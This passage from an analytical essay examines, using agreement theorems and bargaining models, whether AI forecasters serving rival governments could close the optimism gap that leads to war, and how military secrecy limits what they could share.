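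Neeman's limit caps the optimism gap at 1 − r, so some deal suits both sides whenever r is at least 1 minus their combined cost of war. That means an r of at least 0.84 if the combined cost is 0.16, and at least 0.96 if it is 0.04. Even when such a deal exists, a government unsure of its rival's strength may gamble on a lower offer.

Governments may also reveal only a range, such as 60 to 65 percent. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) extends the result to ranges. It considers a situation in which the forecasts are supposed to lie within their ranges, and uses two measures of doubt about it. δ limits how far each advisor can be from recognizing exactly when the situation holds, and ε limits the chance that the forecasts lie outside the ranges when it does. If both are zero, the two ranges must overlap. Otherwise, the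 forecasts can differ by at most the combined width of the ranges plus (2δ + ε) / (1 + δ). With two ranges of 0.05 each and both measures at 0.02, the limit is about 0.16, of which the ranges account for 0.10. Vague forecasts can therefore allow enough disagreement to rule out most of the deals that the costs of war would otherwise make acceptable to both sides, even when they trust each other.

### Forecasts seen through a rival

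Neither government can observe the other's advisor forming its forecast. B sees only the number that A chooses to pass on. To trust that number, B has to believe that A passed it on unaltered, that the advisor stated its real estimate, and that A's leaders rely on that estimate and not on a second, secret one. If B gives each of these a probability of 0.95 and treats them as independent, its confidence in the number is about 0.86. Suppose A is equally confident in B's number, each is equally confident that the other has this confidence, and so on at every level. The forecasts could still differ by up to 0.14. That is close enough when the combined cost of war is 0.16, but not when it is 0.10.

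A confidence of 0.95 at each step is too high for a rival that gains by looking strong. In the earlier example from Slantchev and Tarar, S thought D equally likely to have a 0.7 or a 0.4 chance of winning. As with the announcements in Fearon's model, S would learn nothing from D's claim of 0.7 if D faced no penalty for lying, so S would still give the claim a 0.5 probability of being true. The limit on the difference between their forecasts is then 0.5, which is useless because D's two possible chances of winning are only 0.3 apart.

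Spying would give S more reliable information, but not common knowledge. If S steals D's forecast, S knows the number, but D doesn't know that S knows it. Exchanging confirmations does not necessarily help either. Suppose A sends its forecast, B's system automatically confirms receipt, A's system confirms the confirmation, and so on, with a 1 percent chance that each message gets lost. A government that sends a message and hears nothing back knows that either its message or the reply was lost. Because a reply can be lost only if the message arrived, the government puts the probability that its message arrived slightly below one half. Wherever the chain stops, one side is in this position, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first message. B's receipt of the forecast therefore never becomes common r-belief for any r of one half or more, however many confirmations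 get through.

In Aumann's example, an event becomes common knowledge when two people are both present as it happens and see each other there. The equivalent for two governments would be to watch together as an advisor they both trusted produced a forecast from evidence they both accepted. The forecast would be of little use unless that evidence included each side's military secrets.

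## Reaching agreement by exchanging forecasts

Aumann's theorem applies to forecasts that are already common knowledge, but doesn't explain how two advisors' forecasts would become so. The simplest method is to take turns. One advisor announces its probability, the other updates and announces its own, and so on. *We Can't Disagree Forever* proves that if the two have a common prior and each can receive only finitely many different pieces of evidence, then after some number of turns both will state the same probability and keep to it.

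### A worked dialogue

In the nine-state example, country A would win a war only in states 3 and 4. Advisor 1 knows whether the state is in {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} or {7,8,9}, and advisor 2 knows whether it is in {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} or {9}. Suppose the true state is 1 and advisor 1 speaks first.

| Speaker | Announced chance that A wins | States this rules out | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor 1 | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1 to 6 |
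| Advisor 2 | 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1 to 4 |
| Advisor 1 | 1/3 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Advisor 2 | 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

Advisor 1 would have opened with 0 in states 7, 8 and 9, so its forecast of 1/3 rules them out. Advisor 2 already knew that the state was 1, 2, 3 or 4, so its forecast is still 1/2. It would have announced 0 in state 5 or 6, so announcing 1/2 rules those out too.

Advisor 1 then repeats 1/3, which this time gives advisor 2 new information. At the start, advisor 1 would have said 1/3 in state 4 as well, because it couldn't tell state 4 from states 5 and 6. Now that 5 and 6 have been ruled out, it would recognize state 4 and announce a probability of 1. The repeated 1/3 therefore rules out state 4. Advisor 2 is left with states 1, 2 and 3, and changes its forecast from 1/2 to 1/3.

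If the true state had been 4, the advisors would have started with the same forecasts, 1/3 and 1/2, and then both would have moved to 1. Each advisor uses the other's forecast to work out what the other might have seen, as the forum review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* points out, so they aren't haggling toward a middle figure.

The review also uses an example about coins to show why advisors with the same forecast may both change it after exchanging forecasts. The same reasoning applies to intelligence reports. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win, and there are two independent intelligence reports, each with a 90 percent chance of naming the true winner. Each advisor has one of the two reports, chosen at random, and doesn't know whether its rival has the same one. If each advisor's report names A, both initially give A a 90 percent chance of winning. After exchanging forecasts, each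 allows for the chance that the other has a different report and raises its forecast to about 94 percent. If they compared the reports themselves, they would end at 90 percent if they had the same one and about 99 percent if they had different ones.

The process has to stop because there are only finitely many states to rule out. Once neither advisor's next announcement would rule out anything more, the forecasts are common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal. But for any number n, *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives an example in which the two sides repeat the same conflicting forecasts for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n.

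Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis later proved that almost any finite exchange of probabilities could come from two rational speakers. The only exception is an exchange in which one speaker announces 0 or 1 and the other does not agree at once. In one of their examples, the first speaker says 3/4 every time, while the second answers 1/4 twice and then moves to 3/4. A government that read a long deadlock between the advisors therefore could not tell from the numbers alone whether either was being stubborn.

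### How long the conversation takes

A method that ends eventually is of little use in a crisis if it takes a century. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, started from the conjecture that honest, rational people disagree because reaching agreement takes too much talk. He found that it doesn't. He asked for approximate agreement, meaning that the two forecasts differ by no more than ε, except with probability δ. Two agents with a common prior who take turns announcing their forecasts get there within

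1 / (δε²)

announcements. With ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.1, that is 1 / (0.1 × 0.0025) = 4,000. The number doesn't depend on how much either side knows, so an advisor with a million secret files needs no more turns than one with ten.

With a tolerance of 0.05, the forecasts pass the optimism-gap test if the combined cost of war is at least 0.05. If the combined cost were 0.02, the advisors would need a tolerance of 0.02, and the limit on announcements would rise to 25,000.

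The proof uses the average of an advisor's squared forecast over all states, weighted by the common prior. This average rises as the advisor learns more. After advisor 2 hears advisor 1's forecast and updates, advisor 2's average exceeds advisor 1's by exactly the average squared difference between their forecasts. So as long as the forecasts differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each announcement adds more than δε². The average can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such announcements. In the nine-state example, the average starts at 2/27 for advisor 1. It is 3/27 for advisor 2 after the first announcement and 4/27 for advisor 1 after the next. Advisor 2 then also reaches 4/27, and the growth stops because the two now agree in every state.

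An exact probability can have infinitely many decimal places, so Aaronson also gave a version with two-bit messages. It uses an imaginary outsider who has the same prior as the advisors and hears the whole conversation but has no private information. Each advisor says only whether its own forecast is well above the outsider's, well below it, or about the same. The limit is still of order 1/(δε²), but Aaronson's proof multiplies it by as much as 3,072, a factor he did not try to reduce. In the example, the limit becomes about 12 million messages, or 3 megabytes. If each message took a twentieth of a second to travel between two capitals, 4,000 announcements would take a little over three minutes, and 12 million would take about a week.

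Two sides that announce forecasts in turn sometimes need nearly 1/ε² messages to agree. Aaronson built a case where this happens because each fact that one side reveals matters only in combination with the other side's next fact, so each announcement settles one disagreement and creates another. But he also showed that the two sides could agree in two messages if each sent a short batch of its facts, with increasing random noise toward the end of the batch.

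In this limit, δ is a probability under the prior that the advisors share. If that prior is badly wrong about the world, the true situation may be one that both advisors thought almost impossible, and the limit need not hold there. Aaronson writes that both sides enter the conversation expecting to agree. Lowering δ to 0.001 raises the limit only to 400,000 announcements, but he conjectured that guaranteeing agreement in every state would in some cases take about as many bits as the agents' knowledge contains.

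### Advisors that can't compute everything

Exchanging four thousand announcements would not help advisors reach agreement if each one took a billion years to work out. No real advisor could weigh every possible state of the world, since just 10,000 yes-or-no facts allow 2^10,000 possible states.

Aaronson replaced the full list with samples. His advisors can work out the forecast for any one state and draw random examples of the states either side might think possible. Each advisor samples the situations its rival could be in. For each one, it samples the situations the rival would then think possible, and it continues for as many levels as there are announcements. It uses the resulting tree to interpret its rival's announcements. Both advisors also add a little random noise to their announcements, because an advisor whose forecast lay almost exactly on the line between two messages might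 otherwise need an enormous amount of computing to choose one. The noise at most doubles the limit on the number of announcements. Even a referee with unlimited computing power, who knew all the evidence and read the transcript, could hardly tell such advisors from perfect Bayesians.

The amount of computing grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), though it doesn't grow with the number of facts. Even with ε and δ both at a very loose 1/2, it is more than 2^36,864 steps, which no superintelligence could perform. Aaronson called the procedure impractical and expected later work to improve it greatly, partly because his advisors had no way to draw samples that fit the conversation so far.

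*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirement of Bayesian reasoning. Its motivating example is a doctor and a diagnostic model that have different information about the same patient. It requires only that each party satisfy a form of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which it gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. In the paper's version, this must also hold among the occasions when the other party's last message was the same. For example, when A's advisor says 60 percent and B's advisor replies 70, the event must happen 70 percent of the time. B's advisor must meet this standard for every pair of numbers and in every round of the conversation.

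If both parties meet this condition, they agree within ε on all but a fraction δ of occasions after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, the same limit as Aaronson's. On those occasions their final forecasts are also more accurate than either party's initial forecasts, and longer conversations bring larger gains in accuracy. Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for making any forecasting model approximately meet the condition, whoever it is talking to. An advisor could therefore stay calibrated against a rival that lies, although it couldn't make the rival agree.

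The parties can also agree on what to do without mentioning probabilities. Each names the action it thinks best, and they stop when each thinks the other's choice is nearly as good as its own. This takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, or 200 in the example. But Collina and colleagues assume that both parties judge actions by the same goals, as a doctor and a diagnostic model would. Rival governments have different goals, so their advisors would first have to agree on some third party's goals, then name the action they think best for it.

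These results don't require the cases to follow any particular probability distribution, but they do require many cases, and both sides must see each outcome. Two governments might get such a record from elections, harvests and other countries' battles, but they will never have one for wars between themselves. An advisor could also build a good record on small questions and then lie about a war. For a single event, Collina and colleagues return to assuming Bayesian agents with a common prior.

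### Agreeing without pooling

Suppose A has a device that jams the radio signals guiding B's missiles. The jammer covers one of two possible frequencies and the missiles use one of them. A will win the war if the frequencies match and lose if they don't. Each advisor knows only its own side's frequency and thinks the other side is equally likely to have chosen either, so both put A's chances at 50 percent. As with the six sectors, they agree from the start and further announcements don't change their forecasts, although the two secrets together would show who would win.

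*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) uses an abstract version of this case to show that the conversation can end far from the forecast that all the pooled evidence supports, a possibility that Aaronson's result doesn't address.

The governments could still make a deal based on their shared estimate of 50 percent, but the agreement is fragile. If B's spies find out that the jammer covers the wrong frequency, B will put its chance of winning at 100 percent while A still puts its own at 50 percent, and the optimism gap will rise from 0 to 0.5.

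If B's missiles were known to favor one frequency very slightly, exchanging exact forecasts would reveal the secret, as with the loaded dice. But advisors that stop once their forecasts are within 0.05 of each other would stop before revealing it. In Aaronson's two-bit version, each advisor would report only that its forecast was about the same as the outsider's.

Frongillo and colleagues looked for the kinds of evidence for which agreement implies accuracy. Two pieces of evidence are substitutes if learning one reduces a forecast's average squared error by less when the forecaster already has the other, as with two satellite photographs of the same barracks. The two frequencies are the opposite of substitutes, because either one alone leaves the average squared error at 0.25, but learning the second cuts it to 0.

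Their condition, "rectangle substitutes", requires this to hold throughout the conversation as well as at the start. If A's possible evidence is laid along one side of a grid and B's along the other, announcements narrow the possibilities on each side and leave a smaller rectangle. Within every such rectangle, a piece of evidence must be worth no more to an advisor that knows the other side's evidence than to one that doesn't. Fey and Ramsay's bargaining game with two strengths between 0 and 1 meets the condition. Side 1's strength changes the odds by the same amount whatever side 2's strength is, so learning it is worth the same whether or not the advisor knows side 2's strength.

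When the condition holds, any conversation that brings the advisors' forecasts close to each other also brings them close to the pooled forecast. The forecasts then stay close, because nothing the advisors learn from each other later can move them far. If the condition nearly holds, the guarantee weakens by the amount by which the condition fails.

The proved limits are loose, though. For advisors whose forecasts typically differ by 0.05, the theorem allows an average squared distance from the pooled forecast of about 0.86, which is too large to be useful. To ensure a typical distance of 0.05 from the pooled forecast, the two forecasts would have to match to within about 8 millionths. Machines could match them that closely, since Frongillo and colleagues show that, under the same condition, the number of bits they need to exchange grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

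It is harder to say whether military evidence meets the condition. Counts of tanks and shells probably come close, because having more of them helps in much the same way against most opponents. War plans, codes and countermeasures mostly don't, because their value depends on what the other side has prepared. These are also the secrets governments guard most closely. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) extends the search for such conditions to forecasters that are calibrated rather than perfectly Bayesian.

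Without a condition of this kind, advisors may agree quickly and then disagree again. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) gives an example in which two agents agree on the best action within two rounds but take far longer to reach lasting agreement. In the worst case, the number of steps is of the same order as the number of different observations an agent could have made. If an observation has a million possible values, reaching lasting agreement by exchanging opinions about it could take hundreds of thousands of turns, while revealing the observation itself would take only 20 bits.

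Forecasts that are close in probability can also imply very different costs of war. Frongillo and colleagues point out that forecasts of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 billion for a catastrophe differ by only 0.01. Suppose that catastrophe is a nuclear exchange that would cost a government 100 times the value of what is in dispute. The first forecast adds the full value of the dispute to its expected cost of war, while the second adds almost nothing. They prove versions of both Aaronson's result and their own for measures that treat two such forecasts as far apart. Advisors could use one of these measures for rare disasters and still reach agreement in a number of messages that doesn't depend on how much they know.

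### What an honest announcement gives away

Two superintelligent advisors with a common prior would probably have enough computing power and talking time to reach approximate agreement. But these methods all assume that both sides announce what they really believe, which Collina and colleagues call good faith. Rivals bargaining under threat of war have good reason not to do this.

In the nine-state example, suppose advisor 1 works for B, advisor 2 works for A, and the true state is 4. After the opening forecasts of 1/3 and 1/2, advisor 1 knows that A is certain to win. If advisor 1 honestly announces 1, B has to concede almost everything. If advisor 1 instead repeats 1/3, advisor 2 concludes that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and A settles for about a third of the prize.

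A's government can foresee this. If B's advisor would say 1/3 even in state 4, repeating 1/3 rules nothing out, and advisor 2 stays at 1/2. So in state 1, A has no reason to believe B's advisor, even though it is telling the truth. Advisor 2 has the same incentive to lie in states 5 and 6, where an honest forecast of 0 would reveal that A was bound to lose. However long the advisors talk, their forecasts stay at 1/3 and 1/2, and the optimism gap stays at 1/6.

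## Whether readiness to fight would correct overoptimistic forecasts

Even if rivals lie about their forecasts, their conduct may reveal what they believe. If D turns down a generous offer and moves troops to the border, S's advisor can work out what D would have to know for this to make sense. D's advisor can do the same when S stands firm. Two governments that each expected to win might therefore both lose confidence before any fighting started. Fey and Ramsay's *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) proves a version of this claim. In its model, mutual optimism never causes rational rivals to go to war.

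### A bet on two dice

Their opening example is a game between Alice and Bob. Each rolls a fair die and sees only their own number. They then say simultaneously whether they will play. If both agree, the player with the higher number wins 1 and the other loses 1, while neither wins or loses in a tie. Each also pays a cost c of less than 1/6 for playing. If either declines, both get 0.

Suppose Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to have any of the six numbers. With a 4 she would beat three of them and lose to two, so she expects to gain 1/6 − c by playing, which is positive because c is less than 1/6. With a 3 she expects to lose. She would therefore play with a 4, 5 or 6, and so would Bob.

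This game can be compared with a war by treating declining as an even split of the prize and a tie as an even chance of victory. Winning is worth 2 more than losing, so each player's cost is c/2 as a share of the prize, and the combined cost is c. A player with a 4 has a 7/12 chance of beating an unknown opponent. If both players have 4s, the optimism gap is 1/6, which is more than the combined cost, so no division would suit them both if they relied on these forecasts. If both have 6s, each forecast is 11/12 and the gap is 5/6.

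But Alice's answer matters only if Bob agrees to play, and his agreement is evidence about his number. The table gives her expected gain from playing under four assumptions about when he agrees.

| Alice's roll | Bob plays with any number | Bob plays with 4, 5 or 6 | Bob plays with 5 or 6 | Bob plays only with 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/6 − c | −2/3 − c | −1 − c | −1 − c |
| 5 | 1/2 − c | −c | −1/2 − c | −1 − c |
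| 6 | 5/6 − c | 2/3 − c | 1/2 − c | −c |

If Bob plays only with a 4 or more, Alice can't win with a 4 and should decline. Bob can reason the same way, so neither plays with a 4. Then a 5 can't win either, so they drop it too. (Even with 4s in play, a 5 lost c on average.) Only 6s remain, and a 6 against a 6 always ties and costs each player c. So neither plays, whatever they roll.

No other pattern of play survives. If the lowest number with which Alice would play is smaller than the lowest with which Bob would, she can't win with it, because Bob never plays with a lower number. The same is true of Bob if his is smaller. If the two are equal, neither player can win with that number.

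The players' forecasts don't converge, though, because both decline whatever they roll, so neither learns anything from the other's refusal. Two players with 6s each still believe they would beat a randomly chosen opponent 11 times in 12, counting ties as half. They decline because an opponent willing to play would not be a random one. Readiness to fight can therefore prevent a war without bringing the forecasts together, in this case leaving an optimism gap of 5/6.

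### The theorem

Fey and Ramsay generalize the dice game to two countries with any finite number of possible states of the world. They make five main assumptions:

- The countries have a common prior and draw every inference that their information allows.
- War costs both of them something.
- War happens only if both stand firm. Either country can choose a settlement instead, even when the other wants to fight.
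- The terms of the settlement can depend on the state of the world, including each side's secrets, but not on how the countries behave in the crisis.
- War is publicly observable, so both countries know when it happens.

Under these assumptions, no equilibrium includes a war. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side would gain by departing alone.

The proof works in the same way as Aumann's. Suppose war happened in some set of states, W. Because war is public, W is made up of whole cells of each country's partition. In each of its cells, country 1 chose to fight when it could have settled, so its expected chance of winning there, p_1, was at least its expected share of the settlement, r_1, plus its expected cost, c_1. Averaging over the cells gives the same inequality for the whole of W:

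average p_1 ≥ average r_1 + average c_1

The same is true of country 2. Adding the two inequalities gives

average (p_1 + p_2) ≥ average (r_1 + r_2) + average (c_1 + c_2)

The two chances of winning sum to 1 in every state, and so do the two shares of the settlement. This leaves 1 ≥ 1 + the combined cost of war, which is impossible.

This result is easier to apply than Aumann's theorem in one respect, because neither government has to learn the other's forecast. Each needs to know only that both are ready to fight, which they can see as a public war approaches. But its conclusion is weaker, since it shows only that the forecasts can't both justify a war, while Aumann's theorem implies that they are equal.

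Economists had already proved similar results about trade. The best known, Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey's 1982 no-trade theorem, implies that two people can't have common knowledge that both will gain from trading a risky asset if private information is their only reason to trade. Someone who thinks a share is worth more than its price should wonder what the seller knows. Refusing to trade leaves both people with what they already had. Fey and Ramsay allow the value of the peaceful alternative to be uncertain as well.

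They also showed that if two countries have a hot line and it is common knowledge that they are about to fight, at least one will want to call with a proposal that the other will accept. They concluded that historians should look for other causes of the wars they had blamed on mutual optimism. For 1914 they pointed to the view of the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, that it was better to fight before Russia grew stronger, which is a commitment problem.

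### Errors and different priors

Fey and Ramsay show that the theorem can still hold when each country overlooks part of its evidence, as leaders do when they are inattentive or avoid unpleasant news. It holds if each country never rules out the true state and its sets of possible states are "nested", which means that for any two of them, either they don't overlap or one contains the other.

An example in their appendix shows what can happen otherwise. There are four states, with prior probabilities of 1/4, 3/8, 1/4 and 1/8, and country 1 would win in states 2 and 4. It recognizes both of those when they occur. But in state 1 it thinks the state could be 1 or 2, and in state 3 it thinks the state could be 2 or 3. It should have ruled out state 2 both times, because it would have recognized it. Instead it puts its chances at 3/5 when it is certain to lose. Country 2 knows only whether the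 state is 4, so in the first three states it puts its own chances at 4/7. If the alternative is an even split and war costs each side 0.05, both countries prefer to fight in all three. The summing step fails because the sets of states that country 1 considers possible overlap, so the chance of state 2 also raises its forecast in states 1 and 3.

The theorem's conclusion can also fail if the advisors have different priors. Suppose A and B know everything about each other's forces, but A's advisor has a prior that favors drones over tanks, B's has the opposite prior, and A has the drones. Each advisor puts its own side's chances at 0.7. A's advisor learns nothing from B's willingness to fight, because it already knew that B trusts tanks. If the settlement would be an even split, both sides prefer war when it costs each of them less than 0.2.

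The proof still holds if the priors differ slightly. When the settlement and the costs are the same in every state, its last step requires only that the two averages over W sum to less than 1 plus the combined cost. This is the optimism-gap test applied to the average over all the states in which the countries would fight.

Fey and Ramsay show that any finite game between rational players with different priors is formally equivalent to one in which the players share a prior but misprocess information, and vice versa. A government watching a rival's conduct might therefore be unable to tell whether the rival's advisor started from different assumptions or reasoned badly.

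### Peace on whose terms

Slantchev and Tarar do not dispute the proof, but they object to the rule that either country can impose a settlement on terms fixed in advance. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and war costs each 1/4, so that war is worth 1/4 to both. The settlement gives S 4/5 and D 1/5. D would rather fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's rules S can choose the settlement, and D has to take 1/5. Neither side is uncertain about anything here, so the peace does not result from what they infer from each other's conduct.

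Slantchev and Tarar build a version of the hot line to make the same point. S makes D an offer, and each time D refuses, S can either make another offer or let war begin. S prefers the present division to war, so it keeps making offers that D won't accept, and the present division lasts forever even if war would give D more. Slantchev and Tarar call this result silly. In a real crisis, D could end the talks by attacking, and that possibility forces S to make concessions.

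In their view, optimism causes war through the actions it leads governments to take. A government may make a risky low offer, as in the take-it-or-leave-it model, or send a costly signal, such as mobilizing troops, to change the mind of a rival that seems overconfident. If both sides are very optimistic, such steps can commit them to fighting. An optimistic government may also arm too lightly because it expects a weak opponent, and then fail to intimidate a strong one.

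Fey and Ramsay fixed the terms of the settlement to exclude wars with causes other than optimism. If a country that stood firm could take everything from one that chose to negotiate, both would stand firm and fight even with no uncertainty, which they regard as a war caused by posturing. Slantchev and Tarar reply that the no-war result depends on both the power to impose peace and the fixed terms, and that dropping either assumption allows war when there is enough optimism.

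Part of this dispute is about what to call a war that follows from a risky offer. In the simplest model, S stops being optimistic as soon as D refuses, so Fey and Ramsay don't count the war as one of mutual optimism. The label matters little for governments with AI advisors, because what S learns from D's refusal can't prevent the war if the refusal itself starts it. Slantchev and Tarar are right that a rival can usually attack when it dislikes the terms on offer, so the theorem doesn't imply that there will be peace.

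### When either side can start a war

In their 2011 paper, Fey and Ramsay called the earlier setting a "thought experiment" and turned to games in which either country can start a war alone. They asked whether mutual optimism was necessary or sufficient for war and found that, in general, it was neither. They compared war to the light in an office that two students share. The light is often on when both students are there, but either one can switch it on, so the presence of both doesn't cause it to be on.

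One of their examples concerns a new weapon. Each country is equally likely to be one of three types. Type A can attack with the weapon, type B can defend against it, and type C can do neither. A beats C with probability 0.9, B beats A with probability 0.7, and every other match is even. The alternative to war is an even split of the stakes, and war costs each side less than 1/15 of them. Against an opponent of unknown type, A and B each win with probability about 0.57, so they expect to gain from war, while C wins with probability about 0.37.

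In the only equilibrium, A attacks and the other two types don't. B holds back because its choice matters only when the other country isn't attacking and is therefore a B or a C. Against those types, B has only an even chance of winning because its defense is useless. So two Bs stay at peace although both are optimistic. The same reasoning makes A, the other optimistic type, more confident. If the other country isn't attacking, A's chance of winning is the average of 0.3 and 0.9, or 0.6.

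Better information for one side can then start a war that would not otherwise happen. Fey and Ramsay observe in their 2019 paper that if both countries are optimistic and at peace, giving one of them full information must lead to war. Suppose country 1 acquires an advisor that can identify country 2's type, and country 2 knows this. When country 2 is a B, country 1 never has the better odds, so it never attacks. Country 2 therefore no longer learns anything from country 1's restraint, and its forecast stays at 0.57, which is high enough to make it attack, so two Bs now fight. Of the nine pairs of types, seven now go to war instead of five.

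However, the effect of better information depends on the model. In the model of *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026), improving one side's information makes peace more likely at first if both sides start out equally well informed. If one side is already better informed, a further improvement can make peace less likely.

Fey and Ramsay's general results for games of this kind focus on one-sided optimism. If some type of either country expects more from war than from the settlement, every equilibrium without randomized choices carries some risk of war. In any such equilibrium with a war, war happens in at least one state where the countries are not both optimistic.

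In their 2016 paper, Fey and Ramsay bring bargaining back in and respond to Slantchev and Tarar, who had called S optimistic whenever the probability it assigned to D being strong was low enough for it to make the low offer. Fey and Ramsay point out that this definition itself makes mutual optimism both necessary and sufficient for war. They also show that mutual optimism and war no longer coincide exactly if D is even slightly uncertain about S's strength, because a weak D must then sometimes fight. They conclude that mutual optimism is "at best a partial explanation for war".

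When both sides bargain with secrets, and the recipient of a demand takes unexpected boldness as a sign of strength, some risk of war remains unless even the strongest possible recipient would rather give up the whole prize than fight.

### What firmness would tell an advisor

Human leaders probably don't reason as carefully as Alice and Bob. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (Serena 2019) derives optimism from the common mistake of ignoring the connection between what rivals do and what type of rivals they are. Players who make this mistake expect more from war than players who don't. Bidders at auctions make a similar mistake, called the winner's curse, when they pay too much because they forget that the winner is usually the person with the highest private estimate of the object's value. A superintelligent advisor should avoid such mistakes, so this source of mutual optimism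 would probably disappear.

Slantchev and Tarar's comparison of a trade with a crisis suggests a limit on what the advisor could learn from a rival's readiness to fight. In a trade, only someone who expects to profit will offer a deal, because the other person might accept. The offer therefore reveals confidence, and the other person can respond by withdrawing. In a crisis, a weak government may act ready to fight in the hope that its rival will make concessions instead. Acting ready to fight is therefore evidence of strength only if it carries enough risk of war to deter some weak governments.

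A small game shows how much such evidence can reveal. As in Slantchev and Tarar's model, a strong D wins with probability 0.7, a weak D wins with probability 0.4, and war costs each side 0.1. S believes D is strong with probability 0.2. D can accept a share of 0.4 or stand firm for 0.6. If D stands firm, S can concede or fight. Conceding leaves S with 0.4, while war is worth 0.2 to S against a strong D and 0.5 against a weak one, so S would like to concede to a strong D and fight a weak one.

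If only a strong D stood firm, S would always concede to a firm D, so a weak D would stand firm too. If a weak D always stood firm, S would learn nothing from firmness and would fight. In the game's equilibrium, a weak D stands firm half the time, and S concedes to a firm D one time in three. A weak D that bluffs gets 0.6 when S concedes and 0.3 when S fights, which averages 0.4, the same as it would get by accepting.

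When D stands firm, S's advisor correctly raises the probability that D is strong from 0.2 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 1/3. Its forecast of D's chance of winning rises from 0.46 to 0.50. If D is strong, the optimism gap falls from 0.24 to 0.20, which equals the combined cost of war. The correction stops where S is indifferent between conceding and fighting. If it went further, S would always concede, and a weak D would have more reason to bluff. War breaks out 40 percent of the time, and D is bluffing in two thirds of those wars.

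If S drew no inference from D's firmness, it would fight less often. It would still put the probability that D was strong at 0.2, so it would fight whenever D stood firm. A weak D that knew this would back down, so war would occur only when D was strong, which is 20 percent of the time. S would also do better on average, getting 0.52 instead of 0.48. In this game, an advisor that learns from its rival's firmness gives a weak rival a reason to stand firm.

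The outcome changes if a weak D can't stand firm. Suppose D had to back its demand with a missile test that only a strong D could pass. S would concede 0.6 after a successful test, a weak D would accept 0.4, and there would be no war. But the test would also show S's engineers what to defend against, which D might prefer to keep secret.

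## Military secrets and ways to share an estimate without revealing them

Like D's missile test, many of the facts that would bring two forecasts together also help the rival prepare its defenses. A better advisor draws better conclusions from the evidence it has, but that doesn't make it safer for its government to share evidence with a rival.

### Capabilities that depend on secrecy

Most weapons still work after the enemy learns about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) gives the example of a new tank, and contrasts it with "clandestine capabilities", which may not work at all once the enemy knows of them. If the United States can use a flaw in the electronics of North Korean missiles to disable them before launch, it can do so only until North Korea finds and fixes the flaw.

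Whether an advantage survives being revealed matters for bargaining. Suppose D has found a flaw in S's air defenses that raises D's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.7, and war costs each side 0.1. S doesn't know about the flaw and puts D's chances at 0.4. The two estimates differ by 0.3, which is more than the combined cost of 0.2, so no deal suits both sides. If D's advantage came from extra tanks, D could let S count them. Both sides would then put D's chances at 0.7 and prefer any share for D between 0.6 and 0.8 to war. But if D reveals the flaw, S repairs it, and both sides then put D's chances at 0.4. A deal is now possible, but S won't accept one that gives D more than 0.5. War with the flaw unrepaired is worth 0.6 to D, so D does better to keep the secret and fight.

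The Cold War contest over submarines shows what a country can lose by revealing a military secret. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. American leaders kept this secret because they feared that the Soviets would respond, for example by making the submarines quieter. After a spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviets did respond, and the United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost. Soviet submarines also came to operate closer to home, where aircraft and surface ships could protect them. *Article Review 145* (Holmes 2020) attributes this partly to improvements in Western tracking. As long as the secret held, the Soviets had good reason to think that their missiles at sea were safer than they were. The United States could have corrected this belief only by giving up much of its tracking advantage.

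Antisubmarine warfare is also the main case in *Conceal or Reveal?*, where Green and Long (2020) ask when governments reveal such capabilities in peacetime. They find that governments are more likely to do so when they could potentially duplicate the capability, so that losing it matters less, and when it is doubtful that the rival could counter it. Their earlier article has an example of each extreme. East German intelligence believed that the United States had developed an electronic warfare program, CANOPY WING, to interfere with Soviet command systems. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so the Americans had good reason to keep the program secret. But in 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted radio traffic from the Soviet air defenses to show that Moscow was lying. The Americans had other means of interception,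 and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

A government could also announce what it can do without explaining how, but its rival would probably not believe it. S ignores D's claims of strength for the same reason, since D could make them even if it were weak. A demonstration is more convincing. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets see that its stealth aircraft were hard to detect while apparently feeding them false information about the reasons. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had built a system to counter the aircraft. Holmes recommends the same approach for new weapons, such as showing that a missile can hit ships at a certain range while keeping its technical data secret. A government can then share part of its estimate without revealing the facts behind it. But a rival that learns of the false information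 has reason to doubt the next demonstration.

Governments also hide these capabilities from most of their own officials. According to Green and Long, very few people in Washington have a full picture of American secret programs, and participants in classified war games sometimes have to trust that a weapon exists and will work. An advisor would need access to these programs to include its own side's most valuable secrets in its forecast. With access, it could weigh them together better than any committee, but its forecast would then be secret too.

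### What silence reveals

Economists have an argument that secrets of this kind should not last. If the owner of a piece of information can prove it, others will treat a refusal to do so as bad news. The argument goes back to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981, and *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls its conclusion "full unraveling".

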